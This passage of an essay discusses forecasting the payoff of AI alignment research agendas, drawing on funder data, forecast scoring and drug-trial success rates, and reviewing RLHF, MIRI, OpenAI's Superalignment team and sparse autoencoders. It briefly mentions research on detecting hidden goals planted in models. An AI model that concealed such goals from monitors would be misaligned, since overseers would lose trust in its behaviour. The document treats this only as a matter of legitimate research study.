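# Forecasting which alignment research agendas will pay off before funding them

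## The choice a funder faces and how forecasts are scored

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, including on tasks where those people cannot easily check the work. The field has no settled method, and its researchers pursue many agendas based on different ideas of what might go wrong. An agenda is a line of alignment research with a shared problem and method, and an account of how success would reduce risk.

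Agendas can differ greatly. Interpretability researchers study what a trained neural network is computing internally, hoping to spot a dangerous goal before it shows in behaviour. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* defines scalable oversight as dealing with cases where direct evaluation of a model is impossible or impractical. A typical idea is to have a second model criticise the first model's answers. Mathematical theorists of agents prove theorems about idealised goal-seeking systems, such as whether one would let someone switch it off, and may hardly touch a real model. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third annual map of the field, has about 800 links, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry.

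A funder has to choose among these agendas years before anyone knows which will help. The funder wants payoff, meaning an agenda's contribution to making AI systems safer. Papers and citations arrive sooner and are easy to count, but they are not the same as payoff. Drug companies and science agencies have spent longer than alignment funders trying to forecast which research will pay off and deciding how to spread money when nobody can tell, so much of the evidence comes from them.

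### Who decides, and with how much money

AI companies make some of these choices internally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ their own alignment researchers and seldom publish what the work costs. Some developers also support outside researchers, usually on a small scale. For example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits on the company's Tinker service for safety research on models whose parameters anyone can download.

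Outside the companies, the dominant philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which spends mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of the field's funders, counts 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient in 2025. The next largest funders on its list are Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI; the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic; the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances; and Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation.

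| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Including the smaller funds, the bulletin's figures add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion for 2026. These totals are imprecise because some money is counted twice when one fund gives to another, and because Longview's 2026 figure is its first half-year doubled.

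Not all of this money goes to alignment. The bulletin's definition of AI safety includes policy work, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The budget of Coefficient's Technical AI Safety team is a better guide to funding for technical research. The team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a MATS notice recruiting trainee grantmakers. If the bulletin's $400 million covers the same grants, somewhat more than a third of it went to technical work.

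The bulletin leaves out two British public funders. The UK AI Security Institute makes grants to outside researchers through its Alignment Project. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, has backed mathematical approaches to AI safety.

People must be allocated too, and fellowships do much of this by choosing which projects newcomers train on. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg (2026) collected the projects offered by four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and described such projects as "more like a bet than a menu". The bet extends beyond the fellowship because people who learn one agenda's methods often stay with that agenda.

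Much more money may soon become available. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sorts the giving that could follow into three channels. The company has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of its stock, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. Employees have pledged shares that the news site *TechCrunch* valued at about $23 billion, and the company's matching scheme would add about $53 billion. Together, the fund, pledges and match came to about $144 billion at the 23 November closing price, and the total changes by about $1.6 billion for each dollar change in the share price. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes those pledges as "voluntary,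 revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much or to whom.

Very little of this money will reach researchers quickly. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Most of the money may also go to other causes. Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes for 2026 to 2028, according to *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026). Still, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Even one per cent of that would equal everything Coefficient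 publicly granted for AI safety in 2025.

Money from this source can also disappear. Stan observed that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asks how likely the leading developers are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily exposed to AI, so a fall in AI shares could hurt old and new donors at the same time.

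### What a forecast can be about

Suppose an interpretability team asks for $2 million over two years. A reviewer might forecast a milestone, which is an event with a date, such as the team releasing a working tool by December 2028. She might forecast a technical result, such as the tool finding the hidden goal in at least 80% of models where another team has planted one, with false alarms on fewer than 5% of clean models. Or she might forecast a reduction in risk, meaning that the grant will lower the chance of an AI catastrophe. The funder wants that reduction, but usually nobody can score a forecast of it.

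Forecasts can be scored only against an outcome that a third party can look up, such as a release date, or a detection rate on a test the reviewer fixed beforehand. A reduction in the risk of catastrophe can't be looked up, because we observe only one world. Suppose an agenda cuts that risk from 10% to 9%, which would be an excellent return on almost any grant. If no catastrophe happens, that is almost no evidence that the agenda worked, because the probability of that outcome was 0.91 if it worked and 0.90 if it did nothing, a ratio of about 1.01 to 1. A study designed like a clinical trial would need about 13,500 worlds in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small at the usual 5% significance level.

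Forecasts about common, minor harms are easier to score. A company can run a new monitor on half its traffic, count the incidents in each half and compare the difference with the forecast. The comparison doesn't show whether a drop in everyday misbehaviour also makes a rare disaster less likely.

The agendas' own descriptions show the gap between getting a result and reducing risk. Pragmatic interpretability applies light tools to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* summarises its theory of change as the claim that researchers can quickly build monitoring and control tools with measurable effects on problems such as hidden goals. A funder can check whether the tools find hidden goals in test models, but the claim that finding them prevents a disaster still rests on argument.

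Experts can still give opinions about that step, and *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected some. Of 515 researchers invited, 53 rated areas from a list of 105, using a five-point scale to show how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The first, called tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". The second, called importance, was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Someone could check the tractability ratings after two years, at least roughly, but not the importance ratings, because they assume the problems have already been solved. The samples are also tiny. The top-ranked area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, scored a perfect 5.00 for importance,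 but only three people rated it.

The survey shows a drawback of asking only questions with checkable answers. Eight areas rated high on importance but low on tractability at that budget, including eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows). O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that a two-year window counts against slow work. For the same reason, a funder who backs only agendas with scoreable near-term forecasts will come to favour quick ones, whatever their payoff.

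A grant's counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Even a perfect measure of an agenda's results would leave out what the people and money would otherwise have done. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on ambitious safety research, Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks in detail, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because he thinks the people who did it could have done something better. Many people in interpretability would dispute his judgement, but no list of the agenda's published results could prove him wrong, because his claim also depends on what those people would have achieved on other work.

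The same problem arises with money when several funders like the same project. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, announced commitments of more than $30 million from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. If there was a 70% chance that the other funders of such a project would have replaced one donor's grant, that grant added, on average, 30% of the work it paid for, plus whatever the others did with the money they kept. Coefficient's trainee grantmakers write up possible projects under the headings of importance, neglectedness and tractability, and neglectedness roughly approximates this calculation.

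### Scoring the forecasts that can be checked

For milestones and technical results the standard measure is the Brier score. Write each forecast *f* as a number between 0 and 1, code the outcome *o* as 1 if the project succeeded and 0 if it failed, and average the squared gaps over all *N* projects:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

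The single number combines two skills. Calibration is whether events given a probability of, say, 70% happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination is whether forecasts are higher for the projects that succeed than for those that fail. A forecaster can be much better at one than the other, as two invented reviewers, Ruth and Omar, illustrate. Both assess the same five projects, of which two succeed, and both give an average forecast of 40%.

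| Project | Outcome | Ruth's forecast | Omar's forecast | Ruth's squared error | Omar's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | succeeded | 40% | 80% | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| B | succeeded | 40% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| C | failed | 40% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| D | failed | 40% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| E | failed | 40% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average | 2 of 5 | 40% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Ruth is perfectly calibrated, since she gave every project a 40% chance and 40% succeeded. But because her forecasts are all the same, a funder with money for one project could do no better than pick at random, with a 40% chance of success. Omar gave the successes 60% on average and the failures about 27%, and a funder who followed him would have backed project A, which succeeded. But he ranked C, which failed, above B, which succeeded, so a funder with money for two projects would have got one success, barely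 better than the 0.8 expected from picking at random.

If Omar had halved all his forecasts, his Brier score would have worsened from 0.14 to 0.215, but his ranking of the projects would have stayed the same, and so would the funder's choices. However, he would have led the funder to expect one success from the five projects when two would succeed, and a funder who believed him might have paid for twice as many parallel attempts as it needed. So discrimination matters most for deciding which projects to back under a fixed budget, and calibration for deciding how many to back or whether to spend the money at all.

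Five projects are far too few to tell skill from luck. If every project had a 40% chance and all were independent, exactly two of five would succeed only about 35% of the time, so Ruth's flawless record would be partly luck. This matters for any scheme that relies on past performance. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors can share the cost of grants, invites them to rely on evaluators "with strong track records". In alignment, such a record can include scored milestones and technical results, or colleagues' later opinions, but hardly ever a measured reduction in risk.

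Brier scores are also misleading when success is rare. If one project in twenty succeeds, a reviewer who forecasts 5% for every project scores 0.0475, far better than Omar, without distinguishing any project from any other. To be fair, a reviewer's score should be compared with the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is how often similar past projects succeeded. Someone who always states the true base rate *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for Ruth and Omar's projects. Ruth only matched that score, while Omar's was 42% lower because of what he knew about the individual projects.

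To find a base rate, a funder needs a list of past projects that includes the failures, and must decide which of them are similar to the proposed project. An interpretability grant could be grouped with other alignment grants, with machine learning research in general, or with attempts to found a new science, and these three classes might lead to very different starting forecasts.

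## How drug developers estimate the chance that a project succeeds

Drug developers have commercial databases that track which drugs enter each phase of human testing and which go on to the next. A company must test a new medicine in three phases before it can sell it. Phase I mainly tests safety, traditionally in healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug works against a particular disease. Phase III repeats that test in larger groups and against existing treatments. If the results hold up, the company applies for approval from a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) reports median trial lengths of 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8 years for the three phases.

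### From Phase I to the market

The basic statistic is the phase transition rate, the share of programmes in one phase that go on to the next. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against three diseases counts as three programmes. Multiplying the rates for all the remaining steps gives the likelihood of approval, the chance that a drug entering a given phase reaches the market. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), a white paper from a company that sells trial data, gives the rates for 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these rates.

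| Stage | Share that pass | Programmes left, of 1,000 entering Phase I | Likelihood of approval on entering the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 473 | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 132 | 14.1% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 73 | 50.5% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 | 91.8% |

Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7% chance of approval (0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.067). A forecaster who knows nothing else about the drug should start with that estimate and raise it to about 50% if the drug gets through Phase II.

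The 6.7% success rate describes an imaginary drug that has the decade's average chance of success at every step, much as life expectancy combines this year's death rates at every age. No actual group of drugs had this rate, since most that left Phase III in 2015 had entered Phase I long before 2014, and most that entered Phase I in 2022 have not reached Phase III. If companies have recently become stricter in Phase I, the drugs now passing it may do better in later phases than the older drugs whose Phase III results are in the calculation, and 6.7% would be too low for them.

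Companies do seem to have become stricter. Earlier analyses of the same database put the likelihood of approval at 10.4% in 2014, 9.6% in 2016 and 7.9% in 2021. The biggest change was in Phase I, where the pass rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in 2021–23. According to Citeline, companies now often enrol patients in Phase I and look for early signs of benefit, so they can stop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. Better screening does not seem to explain the whole decline, though, because it should have raised pass rates in Phases II and III, and those fell too.

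Citeline also suggests that the decline could be good news. A company that wanted only successes could develop close copies of existing drugs, so a falling rate might mean that companies are taking bolder bets on diseases such as Alzheimer's, where most attempts fail. For example, twenty programmes that each have a 10% chance of producing a drug worth 1 have a total expected value of 2, while twenty with a 5% chance of producing a drug worth 3 have a total expected value of 3. Success rates alone can't show whether this has happened, because they don't measure the value of the successes. Some of Citeline's own evidence also suggests that bolder bets don't explain the decline. Cancer drugs make up a growing share of programmes and have only a 4.7% likelihood of approval, partly because so many are fast followers of rival drugs rather than bold bets. If companies manage bold bets well, the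 failures should also come early, when they are cheap, but success rates have recently fallen in Phase III, where failure is most expensive.

The trend may also be less steady than it appears in Citeline's series. Wong and colleagues used other databases and found that the success rate fell from 11.2% in 2005 to 5.2% in 2013 and then recovered, although their figure for 2015 is too high because some recent failures were not yet recorded. *Six decades of evidence* draws on a systematic review of published rates and puts the clinical failure rate between about 80% and 91% since the 1960s.

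The latest figures show no further fall. Success rates across the industry did not change in 2025, as Roland (2026) reported in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. The IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs trials and sells health data, reported in 2025 that better Phase III results had raised productivity in 2024. Its *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that this gain had not lasted, as trials grew longer.

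Roland found that one group stood out, programmes at small companies that had used AI, mostly to design the molecule. They passed Phase I 75% of the time over the latest three years, well above similar programmes without AI, but did no better in Phase II. If the whole industry's Phase I rate rose from Citeline's 47.3% to 75% and nothing else changed, the likelihood of approval would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. The group is small, though, and too few of its drugs have completed Phase III to judge how they do there.

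### How the counting changes the answer

Wong and colleagues used two methods to estimate the likelihood of approval for the same company-sponsored programmes from 2000 to 2015. The usual phase-by-phase method, which calculates each transition rate from the transitions in the database and multiplies the rates, gave 6.9%. Following each programme along its whole path and filling in steps missing from the database gave 13.8%.

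The phase-by-phase and whole-path estimates differ because some records are missing. Suppose ten programmes enter Phase II and three go on to Phase III, but the database has no record of the Phase II trial for one of those three. A phase-by-phase count then includes only nine programmes and two successes, or 22%. The whole-path method counts any drug in Phase III as having passed Phase II, which restores the missing programme and gives the correct 30%. Sometimes a company did skip Phase II, but companies tend to do that when the Phase I results are very good, so Wong and colleagues thought it reasonable to count those cases as passes.

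The correction can overstate a phase's success rate. If a drug failed in a Phase II trial that the database missed, the algorithm treats the drug as having stopped after Phase I, so the failure counts against Phase I instead of Phase II. This may partly explain why Wong and colleagues' whole-path rate for Phase II is 58.3%, about twice Citeline's.

Multiplying the three whole-path rates (66.4%, 58.3% and 59.0%) gives 22.8%, not the overall figure of 13.8%. The figures differ because a programme still in Phase III counts as a success in the Phase I and II rates but is left out of the overall figure, since its outcome is unknown. This exclusion probably makes 13.8% too low, because a drug can fail in its first year but needs many years to win approval. Any young field has the same problem, because quick failures are overrepresented among its finished projects.

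The success rate also depends on whether one counts drugs or pairs of a drug and a disease. If a company tests one drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, the success rate is 100% by drug and 20% by pair. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's lead disease, usually the one for which it is furthest along in development, their estimated success rate for the whole path to approval rose from 13.8% to 21.6%.

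Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, calculated success rates without separating trials by phase. For each of 18 large companies, they divided the number of its new drugs that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2022 by the number it had in trials over the same years. The average across companies was 14.3%. Pooling all 274 approvals and 2,092 drugs gives 13.1%, because the average gives a small company as much weight as Pfizer. The average also includes a figure of 22.8% for Amgen, but the paper's own counts of 13 approvals from 95 drugs give 13.7%.

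| Analysis | What it counts | Method | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeline, 2014–2023 | drug–disease pairs | phase by phase | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | drug–disease pairs | phase by phase | 6.9% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | drug–disease pairs | whole paths | 13.8% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2000–2015 | lead disease only | whole paths | 21.6% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues, 2006–2022 | drugs at 18 large companies | first approvals divided by drugs | 14.3% |

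Which success rate to use depends on the decision. An investor buying the rights to a drug needs the share of drugs that win approval for at least one disease, while a company deciding whether to try an existing drug against one more disease needs the share of drug-disease pairs that win approval.

These rates count drugs dropped for business reasons as failures, so they aren't quite the chance that a drug works. Citeline names lack of market potential as a leading cause of stopping, and a drug dropped because a rival reached the market first counts the same as one that harmed patients. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* calls a drug a medical failure if it was unsafe or missed the main goal of its trial, and a commercial failure if there was no news of its development for at least two years. Most studies can't make this distinction and assume that a drug failed if no further development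 is reported. Wong and colleagues, for example, assumed that a programme had ended if nothing followed within 360 days of a Phase I trial, 540 days of a Phase II trial or 900 days of a Phase III trial. *Six decades of evidence* found biological causes for about 77% of the failures for which a reason was available, so business decisions probably account for a minority, though companies choose which reasons to give.

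### From the general rate to one project

Companies usually start from the historical approval rate for a drug's class and phase and then adjust it. *Predicting drug approvals* (Siah, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) describes the adjustment as subjective and the discussions behind it as unstructured, although some companies, including AstraZeneca, have firmer rules. Companies could adjust the rate more systematically by using the evidence on individual features of a project.

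Disease area is the easiest way to narrow the estimate. In Citeline's figures, the likelihood of approval from Phase I ranges from 4.5% for respiratory diseases to 19.1% for blood diseases, so a forecaster who applied 6.7% to every project would underestimate the chance for blood diseases by a factor of nearly three. Forecasters already use narrower rates. For instance, *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* starts from a 10.8% chance of success for a therapy in Phase I, 16.0% in Phase II and 44.1% in Phase III.

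The estimated chance of success also varies with trial design. Some trials use a biomarker, such as a particular mutation in a tumour, to pick the patients most likely to respond. Wong and colleagues calculated a likelihood of approval of 10.3% with this kind of selection and 5.5% without it. In cancer, where most of these trials are, the figures were 10.7% and 1.6%. But only 77 of the cancer programmes that used such a biomarker in Phase III had a known result, and few programmes used one in every phase, so the 10.7% combines results from different drugs. Companies may also be more likely to select patients this way when they already understand the disease well, in which case that understanding would explain some of the difference. When Wong and colleagues widened the definition to include trials testing new biomarkers, the advantage disappeared.

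Genetic evidence can help predict whether a drug will succeed before any trial begins. Most drugs act on a particular protein, known as the target, and a gene carries the instructions for making it. If people born with an unusual version of that gene are more or less prone to a disease, the protein probably plays some part in causing it. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) checked 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease against known genetic associations. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market as those without it. The advantage was largest in Phases II and III, where trials test whether a drug works. The ratio rose to 3.7 when the genetic support came from a catalogue of inherited conditions, where the responsible gene is usually clearer.

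This ratio compares programmes that have genetic support with those that don't, so multiplying it by the overall success rate would overstate the rate for supported programmes. About 4.8% of the pairs now in trials have genetic support. If that share also held for Citeline's programmes, their overall success rate of 6.7% would split into about 6.2% for programmes without support and 16% for those with it. That is a big difference, but about five in six supported programmes would still fail.

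The ratio is a weaker guide to choosing projects in advance because researchers found most of the genetic associations after the drug programmes had begun. This timing does remove one source of bias, since companies can't have pushed those drugs harder because of evidence they didn't have. However, *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review that discusses earlier studies of the same kind, warns that it remains unclear how much genetic support raises the odds when a company uses it to choose a target. Most associations also never lead to a drug. Large genetic surveys have linked 862 genes to type 2 diabetes, and Minikel and colleagues found launched drugs for only 7 of them. Four of those seven were among the 19 genes behind inherited forms of the disease, so genes with this stronger kind of evidence were much more likely to have a launched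 drug.

Statistical models combine many such clues. *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2017) describes models trained on several thousand drug–disease pairs, each with more than 140 features, including the trial's results, how fast it recruited patients, and the sponsor's track record. In MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes* (2019), Lo compared this to judging a racehorse by its pedigree, jockey and track as well as its past results.

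The usual score for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. It measures discrimination, not calibration. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In the earlier example, Omar's forecasts ranked the success higher in five of the six success-failure pairs, so his AUC was 0.83. Ruth's forecasts were all the same, so hers was 0.5. Lo and colleagues' models reached 0.78 for drugs that had finished Phase II and 0.81 for those that had finished Phase III.

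Novartis, a Swiss drug company, then held an internal contest to beat the Phase II model. More than 50 teams trained models on drugs whose outcomes were known before 2016 and forecast 1,998 later cases, of which 186, or 9.3%, won approval. The two best teams achieved AUCs of 0.88 and 0.84, against 0.78 for the earlier model retrained on the same data. If the scores a model gives to successes and failures each follow a bell curve of the same width, a company that backed the top-scoring tenth of the 1,998 cases would pick successes about a third of the time with an AUC of 0.78 and about half the time with 0.88, compared with 9.3% if it picked at random.

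Some of that accuracy would not help in choosing a new project. These models work after Phase II, when a company already has patient data and has spent years on the drug. One of the winning team's features was whether the drug had an official generic name. Companies tend to seek one for drugs they plan to take further, so the feature partly reflected the company's own opinion of the drug. The team also confined its forecasts for trials that ended after 2018 to between 0.1% and 10%, because it thought approval within two years of Phase II was unlikely. Since the data stopped in early 2019, nearly all the recent cases with a known outcome would be failures. The rule was sensible for the contest, but it doesn't help distinguish the good drugs in those trials from the bad ones.

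### What makes these estimates possible

The number of cases matters most, since successes are rare. Siah and colleagues started from 6,901 drug–disease pairs, of which only 796 had won approval. If the true success rate is 10%, a sample of 20 past projects has a 12% chance of containing no successes, and it is too small to show which features successes share.

Fixed phases make drug projects comparable, since Phase II trials test roughly the same thing for every drug. They also provide evidence sooner, because a drug that entered Phase II last year already counts toward the Phase I success rate, though nobody will know for years whether it will be approved.

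Trial registration helps analysts count failures as well as successes. An American law of 2007 requires companies to register their trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and major medical journals refuse to publish trials that nobody registered in advance. Before these rules, an analyst relying on announcements would have found too few failures and set the base rate of success too high, because companies have tended to publicise trials that succeed.

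Finally, the FDA, rather than the developer, decides what counts as success. On Citeline's rates, 933 of every 1,000 programmes fail, and companies stop all but about six of those themselves before they reach the FDA. But companies make those decisions knowing what evidence the FDA will ask for, and they can't turn a failed drug into a success by redefining the goal afterwards.

Approval doesn't measure how much good a drug does, or even how much it earns. AbbVie had the lowest approval rate of the 18 companies Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, at 8.1%, but it also had Humira, an arthritis drug with sales of nearly $200 billion.

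## What has become of alignment agendas so far

Alignment research has no agreed phases, no registry and no outside body that decides what worked. Anyone who wants to calculate a success rate must first decide what counts as progress. Five stages could serve as a rough counterpart to the phases of clinical trials.

| Stage | Evidence that would mark it |
|---|---|
| Stated idea | A public document names the problem, the method and a result that would count against it |
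| First positive result | The method beats a simple alternative in an experiment, or someone proves a theorem the agenda needs |
| Replication by others | A separate group gets the same result on different models or data, or outsiders check the proof |
| Success on frontier models | The method works on one of the strongest models of its day, at a task its developer needs done, and beats the cheapest rival |
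| Use in deployed systems | A developer uses the method to train or monitor a product, or to decide whether to release one |

Drugs go through trial phases in a fixed order, but an AI developer can put a method into a product before any outsider has replicated it. A monitor that catches misbehaviour in this year's strongest model may miss it in next year's, whereas human bodies hardly change between a drug's trials and its sale. Reaching the last stage also falls well short of payoff, since a developer may adopt an alignment method simply to make a better product.

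### Learning from human feedback

Learning from human feedback is the only agenda that has clearly gone from proposal to practical use. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed it for goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns to predict those choices, and the system is then trained to get high scores from that model. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

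OpenAI later applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same kind of training, and other large developers adopted it. Arb Research, the group behind the Shallow Review, classifies such work as "iterative alignment" and estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on it "in some sense".

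The method went from first result to mass-market product in about five years, but people still dispute whether it has made AI safer. According to Arb Research's summary, the case for iterative alignment depends on two assumptions, that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that training a model towards what people want also steers it away from what they don't want. There is some evidence against the second assumption. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones.

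Some critics argue that the method mainly made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought more money into AI and left less time to make it safe. Christiano replied in 2023 that the work had sped AI up somewhat but was still worth doing. Informed people therefore disagree about whether even the field's clearest success paid off overall.

### Two programmes that their organisations ended

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, took a very different approach. In its 2014 research agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that building a reliably safe superintelligence would require a better mathematical theory of ideal reasoning, such as how an agent should reason about itself or about calculations it hasn't finished. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction (2016), is an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements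 before anyone has proved them. If those probabilities were market prices, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

That was a real first result, with proofs outsiders could check, but it didn't lead to a method for making an actual AI system safe. In 2018 MIRI announced new research directions that it would keep private by default. In December 2020 it said this research had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. By 2024 MIRI was putting policy and public communication ahead of research.

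MIRI was unusually frank about the failure. But it had published little of the work, so outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were wrong or the team stopped too soon, and another group could spend years repeating the attempt. Wider mathematical work of this kind, known in the field as agent foundations, continues without MIRI's backing, and Arb Research still listed it as an active agenda in 2025.

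OpenAI's Superalignment team began with a deadline, which most agendas lack. In July 2023 the company said the team would solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. They planned to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and have it do much of the remaining work.

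The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), used a weak model as a stand-in for human supervisors of a superhuman one. The researchers trained a strong model on the weak model's error-prone answers, then measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model had closed:

Gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks when it had a teacher about as able as GPT-2 and an extra term in training that rewarded confident answers. Weak supervision worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer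 to real alignment training.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved their Superalignment team. Leike wrote that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Arb Research found no named successor to the team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI in 2025.

In the language of drug development, this looks more like a commercial failure than a medical one, since the team ended before anyone had shown that its method couldn't work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that 2 to 20 full-time researchers still work on the method. Anthropic, Leike's new employer, also picked up the idea of automating the research. Its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which Claude looked for better ways to use weak models to teach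 stronger ones. The four years end in July 2027, and whoever scores OpenAI's forecast will have to decide whether progress at a rival counts.

### Sparse autoencoders and the change of course in interpretability

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpreting a neural network's internal activity. It became popular because individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can interpret the network.

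To do that, they train a second, simpler network on the first one's activity. At any moment that activity is a list of numbers *x*, and the autoencoder learns to rebuild it from a large dictionary of directions *d*:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths *f* are zero for any given input. Researchers hoped that each direction, or feature, would stand for one concept, including concepts such as deception.

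Early progress was fast. In 2023 Anthropic and a separate group led by Hoagy Cunningham each extracted readable features from small language models. In 2024 Anthropic did the same for its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did so for GPT-4. A funder in mid-2024 would have seen a first result, a replication and a demonstration on frontier models within about a year.

The earlier work on sparse autoencoders lacked a comparison with a simpler method. Google DeepMind's team tried to use the autoencoders' features to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and reported in March 2025 that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the network's activity, did better. The team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and by the end of that year it had revised its whole approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering"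 to solving concrete problems and measuring progress on test tasks, and urged other researchers to do the same.

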